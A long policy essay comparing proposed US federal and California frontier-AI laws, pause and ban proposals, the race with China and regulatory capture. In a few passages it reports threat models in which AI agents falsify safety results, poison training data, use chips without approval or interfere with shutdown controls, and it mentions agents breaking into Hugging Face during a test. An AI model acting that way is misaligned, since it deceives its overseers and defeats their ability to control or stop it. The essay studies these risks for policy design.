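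The term "near-term" could cause the most trouble. In Holden Karnofsky's hypothetical, an attacker has about six months to make a biological weapon with a model's help. A developer could argue that a danger six months away is not near-term, but if the government waited, the attacker might already have the model's advice. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk must exist now or soon, but the deaths could come later. Anthropic's draft may contain a similar definition, although public accounts of it do not mention one.

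The draft is also narrower than the framework Anthropic proposed in June. Under that framework, an agency might have banned further releases if a company skipped its outside evaluation. Under the draft, the government could block a model only for imminent danger, and automated AI research is no longer among the listed causes. Anthropic told reporters that the draft was consistent with its framework, which included court enforcement as an option. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft sensible and said it went further than other leading developers had, according to UA.News' *Anthropic circulates AI bill among US lawmakers*. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

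### An unclear result under two bills

The difference between the two bills matters most when a test result is unclear. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, big enough to need a verifier, has released Model D. An outside evaluator gives 40 novices a harmless laboratory task about as hard as making a biological weapon. Nine of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with four of the 20 who use only a search engine. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 9 per cent of the time. The evaluator thinks the danger is probably real and reports it as imminent. A second trial with 200 novices would take 40 days.

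Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend Model D within days on a preliminary determination, but would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The suspension could last up to 45 days, long enough to finish the second trial. If that trial confirmed the danger, the Secretary could issue a 90-day order. If it showed the model was harmless, the company would have lost up to 45 days of sales, worth almost $2.5 billion if all its revenue came from Model D.

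Under Anthropic's draft, Model D would stay on sale while the department prepared its case. The company would argue that the first trial was small and that any attack was months away, and the judge might reasonably wait for the second trial. If the second trial confirmed the danger, attackers would have had at least 40 more days to use the model. A temporary court order could prevent this. Anthropic suggested provisional remedies for imminent risks in June, but accounts of the draft do not mention them.

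Both bills set the danger threshold at harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, yet they could treat the same model differently for over a month. When it is uncertain whether a model is dangerous, the FRONTIER Act lets the government put the burden of that uncertainty on the company, while Anthropic's draft would probably leave more of it with the public.

Neither bill would stop Model D if the Commerce Department chose not to act. The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to issue an order but does not require one, and under Anthropic's draft only the department could go to the judge. A government worried about falling behind China could leave the model on sale. Congress could prevent this by making the suspension automatic once an evaluator reported an imminent risk, but then one evaluator's mistake could take a harmless model away from millions of people.

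### Objections to these proposals

Today's tests are arguably too weak to support such decisions. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, and Khan says there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. The problem may get worse. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

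Anthropic accepts that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. It proposes to start with developers' own tests and a second opinion from outside, while the government helps to build up the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods became obsolete. These measures might eventually produce better tests, but until then courts and officials would have to deal with unclear results. Weak tests keep harmless models off the market if developers have to prove safety, but both bills require the government to prove danger, so weak tests would leave dangerous models on the market.

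The second objection is delay. None of these proposals requires permission for each release, although David Sacks's phrase "DMV for AI" describes companies queuing for it. OpenAI's blueprint would make some releases wait for an evaluation, but only until the deadline. The other main burden is paperwork, which is hardest on small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the Act focuses on "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. That would protect most start-ups, although one that grew into a large developer would face an audit and several new reports at once.

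Others worry that a government could use these powers to punish a company it disliked or help one it favoured. Amodei shares the concern and wants protections against political favouritism. Even without a safety law, the US government can already interrupt access to a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic said that US export restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June. The restrictions ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

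Anthropic's draft addresses this worry by requiring a judge's approval in advance and barring other agencies from acting. The FRONTIER Act relies instead on written findings, orders that expire and a hearing. The act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though they could presumably still use export controls for other reasons. Requiring a judge's approval first protects a company better from political pressure but slows the response to a real danger.

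Khan's main objection is that Congress could override state laws immediately, while a federal testing system would take years to build. Under the FRONTIER Act, existing large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. Verification might not begin until a year after the government licensed its first verifier. If the bill overrode SB 53 on the day it became law, Californian developers could spend a year without any enforceable framework. Congress could close this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties began.

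### Prospects in Congress

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees that day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

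In mid-September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft of a separate Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

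Democrats won that election and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their leaders had not decided which committees would handle AI. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for a law on frontier models and sees support in both parties, but warns that divided government makes the law's scope and timing uncertain. Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto by President Trump.

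## Proposals to slow or ban development

The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend work on a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Other proposals would limit development before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Their supporters argue that a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, during which the model could do harm or help build a more dangerous successor.

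*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes what could go wrong if AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did most of a developer's research. Agents with harmful goals could falsify the results of safety experiments, plant dangerous knowledge in the next model's training data, or use the company's chips for unapproved research.

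Even if every AI agent did as it was told, AI-run research might produce dangerous abilities faster than governments could notice them. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British testing institutes tested frontier models only before external release and could not track what companies used internally. Someone who stole a system that could improve itself might also end up with a far more dangerous system than the one they took.

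Clymer and colleagues call their account of rapid self-improvement speculative. In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no AI system disclosed so far set its own research agenda or designed its own successor. Harm during development is less hypothetical, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own tests. A rule about releasing models to customers would not have applied.

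### Amodei's five principles

Common Dreams summarises a five-part law that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators would work inside each company. A waiting period would slow the use of new models in AI research. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

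The fifth part is the vaguest. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes it as a halt to development when a model passes certain thresholds. According to techtrenches.dev, a government agency would set the thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without matching safeguards. That would turn the if-then commitments in companies' own frameworks into law, so the companies could no longer rewrite them.

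In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law.

The waiting period comes closest to a bright-line rule. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that a developer with a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A competent agency could extend the wait considerably at its discretion. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to *Anthropic: Καθυστερεί η προεκπαίδευση του νέου μοντέλου* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), he wants the wait to keep people involved in development and give them time for longer safety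 tests and better security.

Under the proposal, a company could still sell the new model during the wait and use its older models for research. It could apparently also use the new model for safety work, which Anthropic's 14-day version expressly exempts.

A court can easily count 90 days, but it would first have to decide whether a model was significantly more capable, and which models to compare it with. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 March that is far more capable than any other, and company B finishes an equally capable one on 1 May. If the law compares each model with its developer's previous ones, both companies wait 90 days. If it compares each model with the best in existence, only A has to wait. A may not use its model for research until 30 May, 29 days after B can start. The first definition is fairer, and it gives B no reason to delay its model so that only A has to wait.

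Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning may help researchers catch the model deceiving them and also make the next model better at mathematics. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases.

People outside the company could not see a breach, so an inspector would need records of which research jobs had used the new model and for what. Sarma and colleagues found that frontier developers do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, or how much computing power they give to experiments run by AI. According to Punto Informatico, six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as an employee at Anthropic since mid-October. But Mowshowitz says that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.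 A law could require companies to keep the records and make it an offence to withhold them from the evaluators.

Amodei has promised to make legislation of this kind one of his top priorities, but he names no bill or sponsor in his essay. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with much of the essay but doubts the promise. In comments quoted by Common Dreams, he says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, its October draft, did not attempt what Amodei now proposes. He suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports that bill.

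### California's cap on automated research

On 18 November, Governor Newsom presented recommendations that would go well beyond SB 53. The state would set baseline standards for every large developer, according to Random Lengths News. Independent organisations licensed by the state would test models throughout training, development and deployment, and give regulators their unredacted findings. A company could no longer comply just by following a framework it had written itself.

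State officials could also order a company to shut a model down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of people losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. In the earlier example of Model D, California could act faster than a federal judge could under Anthropic's draft bill, but officials would first have to decide whether a trial with 40 novices was compelling evidence.

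Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. This is partly an engineering problem, because a model with access to the company's systems might be able to interfere with the shutdown controls. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the plan requires "kill switches" that a company's own AI systems cannot compromise.

The most novel recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Wiblin explains that the state could limit the computing power a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research. CalMatters adds that companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate development. Once the state had set the limit, this could be a bright-line rule, because a company would break it by exceeding a stated amount. Unlike Amodei's wait, the cap would not require anyone to decide whether one model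 was significantly better than another.

Regulators would still have to decide which computing power counts toward a cap. Suppose 1,000 AI agents run on 500 chips and plan experiments that use another 20,000. If the cap is 5,000 chips and covers only the agents, the company is well below it. If it also covers their experiments, the company has used more than four times its allowance. Counting the experiments makes more sense, because the agents learn from them, but a company could then have a human sign off on each experiment and call it human research. The state would need to define how much of the work a person must do for research to count as human.

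A cap on the chips AI agents use for research would weaken as methods improved. If agents learned to get the same results from half as many chips, a fixed cap would allow twice as much research. The state would have to keep lowering the cap, probably against the companies' objections. It would find breaches by comparing a company's disclosures with records from the software that assigns work to chips. A company could falsify those records, but would find it hard to do so consistently if inspectors visited often.

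Wiblin thinks California may be better placed to act than Congress. Its governor and legislature broadly agree, and the president cannot veto its laws. Companies could not move their researchers out of the state within months, and a California law could apply, with some limits, to any company that does business there. He expects the main threat to such a law to come from the courts. He also thinks there is little time, because full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as the summer of 2027. That date is uncertain, but a legislature that waited for certainty could easily act too late.

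None of these proposals is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on shutdown powers and incident reporting.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

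Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives a broader definition, which covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks and any that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already meet this definition. The bill's text, as Stan describes it, makes that harder to argue, but it allows companies to get closer to the danger before they break the law.

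The first definition depends heavily on which tasks and which humans the court chooses. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 70 of 100 cognitive tasks but beats a specialist in the task on only 40. The ban might cover the model if the court compared it with average adults, but not if the court compared it with specialists. The second definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test whether a model meets it by letting the model try. A court would have to rely on experts' predictions of what the model could do.

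Clear wording matters more than usual in this ban because individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Even if the ban survived in court, a cautious engineer could not be sure in advance which project would break it.

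Enforcement would also have to begin before anyone finished building a banned system, because testers can compare a model's abilities with people's only after it is built. The sponsors would therefore have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence monitor frontier systems at every stage. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Stan reports that one warning sign would be a system's ability to change its own functions.

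The bill's temporary pause is much clearer. It would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, less than half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Regulators could enforce the pause using records of chip use, although later training and borrowed models would cause difficulties, as they do for any compute threshold.

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, but the bill sets no deadline for either. A president who wanted a permanent pause could leave posts empty, and one who wanted to end it could fill them with people who would write weak rules. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, whereas the FRONTIER Act would not make companies wait for permission.

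Some employees of leading developers support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican Congress, and most Democrats who want an AI law have asked for a milder one.

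Sanders has also published a bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, that would stop the construction of new AI data centres. Inspectors could easily detect a breach, since a large data centre takes many months to build and is visible in satellite images. But the moratorium would also block computing power for hospitals and schools, and developers could continue the most dangerous research in their existing data centres.

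### International red lines

In this debate, a red line is something that governments agree no AI system or developer may do. In 2024, according to Clymer and colleagues, scientists from several countries proposed that AI systems should never improve themselves or one another unless people expressly approved and took part. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, issued in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but left governments to decide what those limits would be.

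A month later, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift the ban only once there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This puts the burden of proof on developers, but someone would still have to decide what counts as consensus.

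The 2024 red line defines the forbidden act most clearly, but Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval. An engineer could approve 1,000 AI-written changes a day, at under 30 seconds each, while understanding few of them. A stricter rule could require the engineer to explain each important change to an inspector. This is close to Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, however much of the work AI does.

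Clymer and colleagues also tried to define when AI has taken over most of a developer's research. They say this happens when giving up AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than dismissing half its software researchers and engineers. No company would run that experiment, and they say their thresholds are meant to help people communicate and should not trigger action.

OpenAI proposed its own red line the day Amodei published his principles. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same. As techtrenches.dev notes, OpenAI gave no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. A company acting in good faith could still break this promise if it misjudged whether it had control.

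In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced developers in different countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The company suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, Scientific American reports. Inspectors under those treaties could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. Inspectors could also count AI chips, but to enforce a ban on AI self-improvement they would have to know what the chips were being used for.

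### Whether the limits would work

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short. He says companies could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and that nothing in the proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating".

An invented example gives him some support. Suppose each new model can build its successor in 30 days, and each successor makes research twice as fast. For simplicity, suppose also that older models contribute nothing and the 30 days never shrink. The company could build about twelve generations in a year without a wait, but only three with a 90-day wait, because each cycle would take 120 days. Research would still be eight times as fast after a year, which most people would call a dramatic acceleration, but people would have had three 90-day periods to find a problem.

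The wait therefore limits how often the self-improvement cycle can repeat, but not how much models can improve each time. It also allows full self-improvement, because a model could design its successor alone once its wait was over. Amodei would presumably answer that the agency could extend the wait, but that would bring back a regulator's discretion when commercial and political pressure was greatest. A better fixed rule might lengthen the wait automatically when models began improving faster, provided that the law specified a measure of improvement that companies could not easily manipulate.

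Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, raise a different objection, arguing that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Companies could then carry on as before with official approval. METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that they are right about the limits of testing.

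Their objection is strongest against the parts of Amodei's plan that require a judgment on each model, such as the power to block one. It is weaker against a fixed wait, which could apply to every new frontier model whatever its test results. A general pause avoids the problem for longer, because nobody has to assess each model while it lasts. But someone must eventually decide when to end the pause, and would then need the measurements that Westover and Sheffield say do not exist. Their main disagreement with Amodei is over whether development should stop while the danger is unknown, as they would prefer, or continue more slowly.

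Other critics think almost any limit would do more harm than good. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei worries at length about whether AI will behave well but never about the officials who would control it. If one agency can stop every frontier developer, a foolish or corrupt agency can do enormous damage. That risk is a good reason for written limits on the agency's power, short-lived orders and a right of appeal. It also favours a fixed waiting period over an agency with broad powers, since a fixed period leaves officials less discretion to abuse.

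Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less hostile to slowing AI but still unsure it would be worthwhile. They fear governments would regulate badly and delay useful technology. They recommend preparing now by agreeing on thresholds at which automated research would become severely dangerous. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would preserve more of the benefits than a ban, but the incentive would have to be worth more to a company than winning the race.

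Delay also harms patients if AI would have helped to cure them, and the proposals differ greatly in how much of this harm they risk. Amodei's wait would leave hospitals free to use every model on the market, including the newest, and would postpone only later models. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could postpone those later models for years.

### Whether rivals abroad would wait

The most influential objection in Washington is that American limits would not bind China. If American developers waited while Chinese ones did not, a Chinese company might build the most powerful systems first. The United States would then lose its military and economic advantage, and the danger of an uncontrolled AI would remain. President Trump has refused to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

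How much the United States would lose by waiting depends on the size of its lead. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. He has an interest in the answer, but it is not obvious which answer would suit him, because a long lead supports his case for slowing down and a short one supports his case for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

Test scores also show a gap. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of general ability in late September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The next two open models in that comparison were also Chinese and scored 45 and 44. A 12-point difference can't be converted precisely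 into months of lead, and a Chinese company may have better models that it has not released.

If each 90-day wait shortened an American developer's lead by 90 days, two waits would erase a six-month lead and four would erase a 12-month lead. A company that built two significantly better models a year would lose those leads in one and two years, respectively. If the waits lasted 60 days, it would take three to erase a six-month lead and six to erase a 12-month lead.

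These figures assume that all research stops during a wait. Amodei would bar only one use of one model, so researchers would keep working with help from older models. The lead lost is the length of the wait multiplied by the share of progress that the barred model would have contributed. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which gives a rough idea of that share. According to techtrenches.dev, METR thought AI help probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

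If the earlier pace was 1, the pace is 2 with AI help and about 1.2 without it. A company that gave up all AI help for 90 days would therefore lose 40 per cent of its progress in that period, or 36 days' worth. If it kept using its older models, the loss would depend on how much faster the new model would have made its research. The last two rows of the table use invented figures for that speed-up.

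| What happens during a 90-day wait | Lead lost | Waits to use up six months | Waits to use up 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research stops | 90 days | 2 | 4 |
| People work without any AI help | 36 days | 5 | 10 |
| Older models help, and the new one would have made research 10 per cent faster | 8 days | 22 | 44 |
| Older models help, and the new one would have made research five times as fast | 72 days | 2.5 | 5 |

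METR's estimate of the speed-up is rough, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the loss in the second row between about 17 and 48 days. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, which may not reflect research as a whole.

Still, the 90-day wait would set research back very little while new models improve it only slightly. The setback would approach the full 90 days when a new model would speed research up enormously, which is also when the wait is most needed. A legislature could therefore adopt the wait now without slowing research much, but it should expect companies to lobby hardest for repeal just as self-improvement accelerates.

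Sales and theft could each make the wait more harmful. If the developer sold its new model during the wait, a Chinese company might buy access and use it for its own research while the developer could not. The developer could forbid this in its terms of sale but would struggle to detect it. Theft would be worse, because a lead over China means little if China has a copy of the leader's model. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing model weights from American companies. The risk of theft is also a reason to spend the waiting period on security.

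Amodei mainly replies that the United States can slow China down by other means. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and protection against theft and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. In TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he describes a larger lead as "breathing room". If the controls added three months to the American lead, they would offset one 90-day wait, even if the wait shortened the lead by the full 90 days. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips, and Wiblin thinks majorities in both parties would support stronger controls.

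However, the controls make cooperation harder. According to Alberto, China's Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Wiblin expects the controls to eventually make cooperation easier by giving the United States something to trade for a treaty.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel, but thought in September that a global pause was unlikely. The channel could help each government learn of an accident in the other country, but it does not oblige either to slow down.

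Any treaty would need a way to check that both sides were keeping it. Fist and colleagues want the government to fund technology for verifying agreements between countries that do not trust each other. Inspectors could probably verify a limit on the number of chips in a data centre, and perhaps one on the size of training runs. Amodei's wait would be much harder to check abroad, because it depends on which model a researcher used and why. A treaty might therefore have to use a cruder limit than a domestic law, even though it would stop some harmless work.

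Mowshowitz thinks the objection is weaker than Amodei allows. He believes the American lead is larger and doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier far if they caught up. If they advance partly by copying American methods and training on American models' outputs, slower American progress would slow them too. Nobody can be sure of this, since Chinese companies have not yet had to lead.

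The objection about foreign competitors also leaves out competition among American developers, who probably worry most about each other. If they are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, a company that alone stopped all research for 90 days could lose its entire lead. If a law made its American rivals wait as long after each comparable model, the gap between them would stay about the same, and each would lose only part of its lead over China.

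## Regulatory capture

A law that delays every American developer equally also keeps the leading developer ahead. Some of Anthropic's critics therefore suspect it of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation towards the interests of the firms it regulates. Others suspect capture because they think the one federal bill the company has promoted is too weak.

### The theory

The economist George Stigler set out the standard version of the idea in 1971, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that industries usually acquire their regulation by giving politicians votes and money, and often use it to keep out new competitors. Many economists had instead treated regulation as a way for governments to protect the public when markets failed. In one test, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier loads where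 farms used many lorries, and where railways faced little competition from lorries because they mostly carried goods over long distances.

The theory depends on how unevenly a rule's costs and benefits are spread. Suppose a rule would save each of 200 million people $5 a year and cost five companies $100 million each. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it, and hardly anyone will spend an afternoon defending it to save $5.

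Later writers stopped assuming that industries want strict rules. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines capture as the process through which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms", which includes weakening or preventing it. This definition is so broad that it could cover every successful lobbying campaign. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, which requires that a policy harm the public interest and that industry influence brought it about. Under this definition, a rule that helps Anthropic is not capture if it also helps the public.

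Regulators can be captured without corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that policymakers who know little about AI sensibly ask those who know more, mostly the dominant companies. Groups other than the regulated firms might also sway an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central regulator partly because AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, health companies, universities and other established groups, who would also press the regulator for protection.

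### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and his co-authors interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways in which industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of his colleagues then classified the answers independently.

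Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by arguing that regulation would lose a race with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. Only four experts counted donations as important. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation as a barrier to competitors. One thought such barriers hardly mattered "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

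One interviewee, a European expert, thought influence might matter most before anyone has written a draft, because the first draft determines what everyone later argues about. Another, a former congressional staffer, said companies like to fight over technical details, where they have most of the data. Some experts worried that voluntary policies, including Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for legislation. SB 53 partly supports this concern, since it legally requires a practice that leading companies had already adopted.

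Staff also move between government and industry. Two experts separately mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official and critic of the technology industry, who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption for it in the EU's AI Act. Officials who hope for such a job may be lenient with a future employer, but a government that banned these moves would lose people who understand the technology. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, also reports such moves, as well as retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

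Most of Wei's interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any American frontier AI law existed and before AI companies' backers began spending heavily on elections. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how companies influence policy than of how much influence they have.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

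Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model for AI regulation. The FAA had the power to keep the Boeing 737 MAX out of service but approved it, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

The FAA has long delegated some of its checks to manufacturers' employees because it has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner. These employees once reported to the agency, but under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, they reported to Boeing managers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

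In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to update its 737 quickly. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed it.

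During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but many of the officials assessing the aircraft did not learn of the change. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training crews needed.

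After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came in March 2019. A House committee later found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions. It also reported a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work said they had felt undue pressure.

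Part of this was deception, which can defeat an independent regulator too. But Boeing could deceive the FAA so easily because the agency had come to rely on Boeing for the facts. Without those facts, the FAA's power to refuse approval was of little use. The embedded evaluators and licensed verifiers in the AI proposals would at least not be the developer's employees, but they would depend on the developer for access and, under most of the proposals, for their fees.

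### Whether strict rules protect incumbents

David Sacks has accused the AI industry's pessimists of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Vice President JD Vance suggested something similar in 2025. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made the same charge against Amodei when he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Washington Examiner compares Amodei's plans to letting brand-name drugmakers design the approval process for generics.

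A good way to test the charge is to see which companies the rules would cover. Suppose a start-up has $40 million in annual revenue and spends $300 million a year on AI, while a larger challenger has $600 million in revenue and spends $2 billion. Both have had these figures for three years, and each has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| | Start-up | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and other light duties | Full duties, including a safety framework |
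| Anthropic's June framework | Not covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports on incidents and new models | Safety framework and annual audit |
| Pause in the Sanders and Casar bill | Must stop | Must stop |

Apart from the pause, these measures put little burden on the start-up. The FRONTIER Act also applies its heaviest duty, continuous outside verification, only to companies far larger than either of these. An incumbent trying to keep out rivals would be unlikely to design the Act that way.

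The challenger has more reason to complain. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 3.3 per cent of the challenger's revenue but only 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion. Still, the challenger already spends a hundred times the compliance cost on AI, so the cost of chips is a much higher barrier than the cost of audits. Frazier (2026) writes in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that the revenue floors spare them, and he worries that "nebulous" safety standards favour incumbents. If so, a clear rule should suit small companies better than a vague one, because they can follow it without a large legal department.

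Some rules could protect incumbents wherever the floors are set. A duty to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be very hard for companies that publish their weights to meet, since nobody can recall the copies. An antitrust exemption that let developers agree to slow down might also let them agree to keep prices high. The charter in the Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to get permission to enter the business at all, which is close to what Stigler had in mind, although the bill's sponsors are not allies of the industry.

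The charge is also hard to reconcile with the example of OpenAI. It is as much an incumbent as Anthropic, yet its president and investors have funded a campaign for lighter rules.

### Whether weak rules block stronger ones

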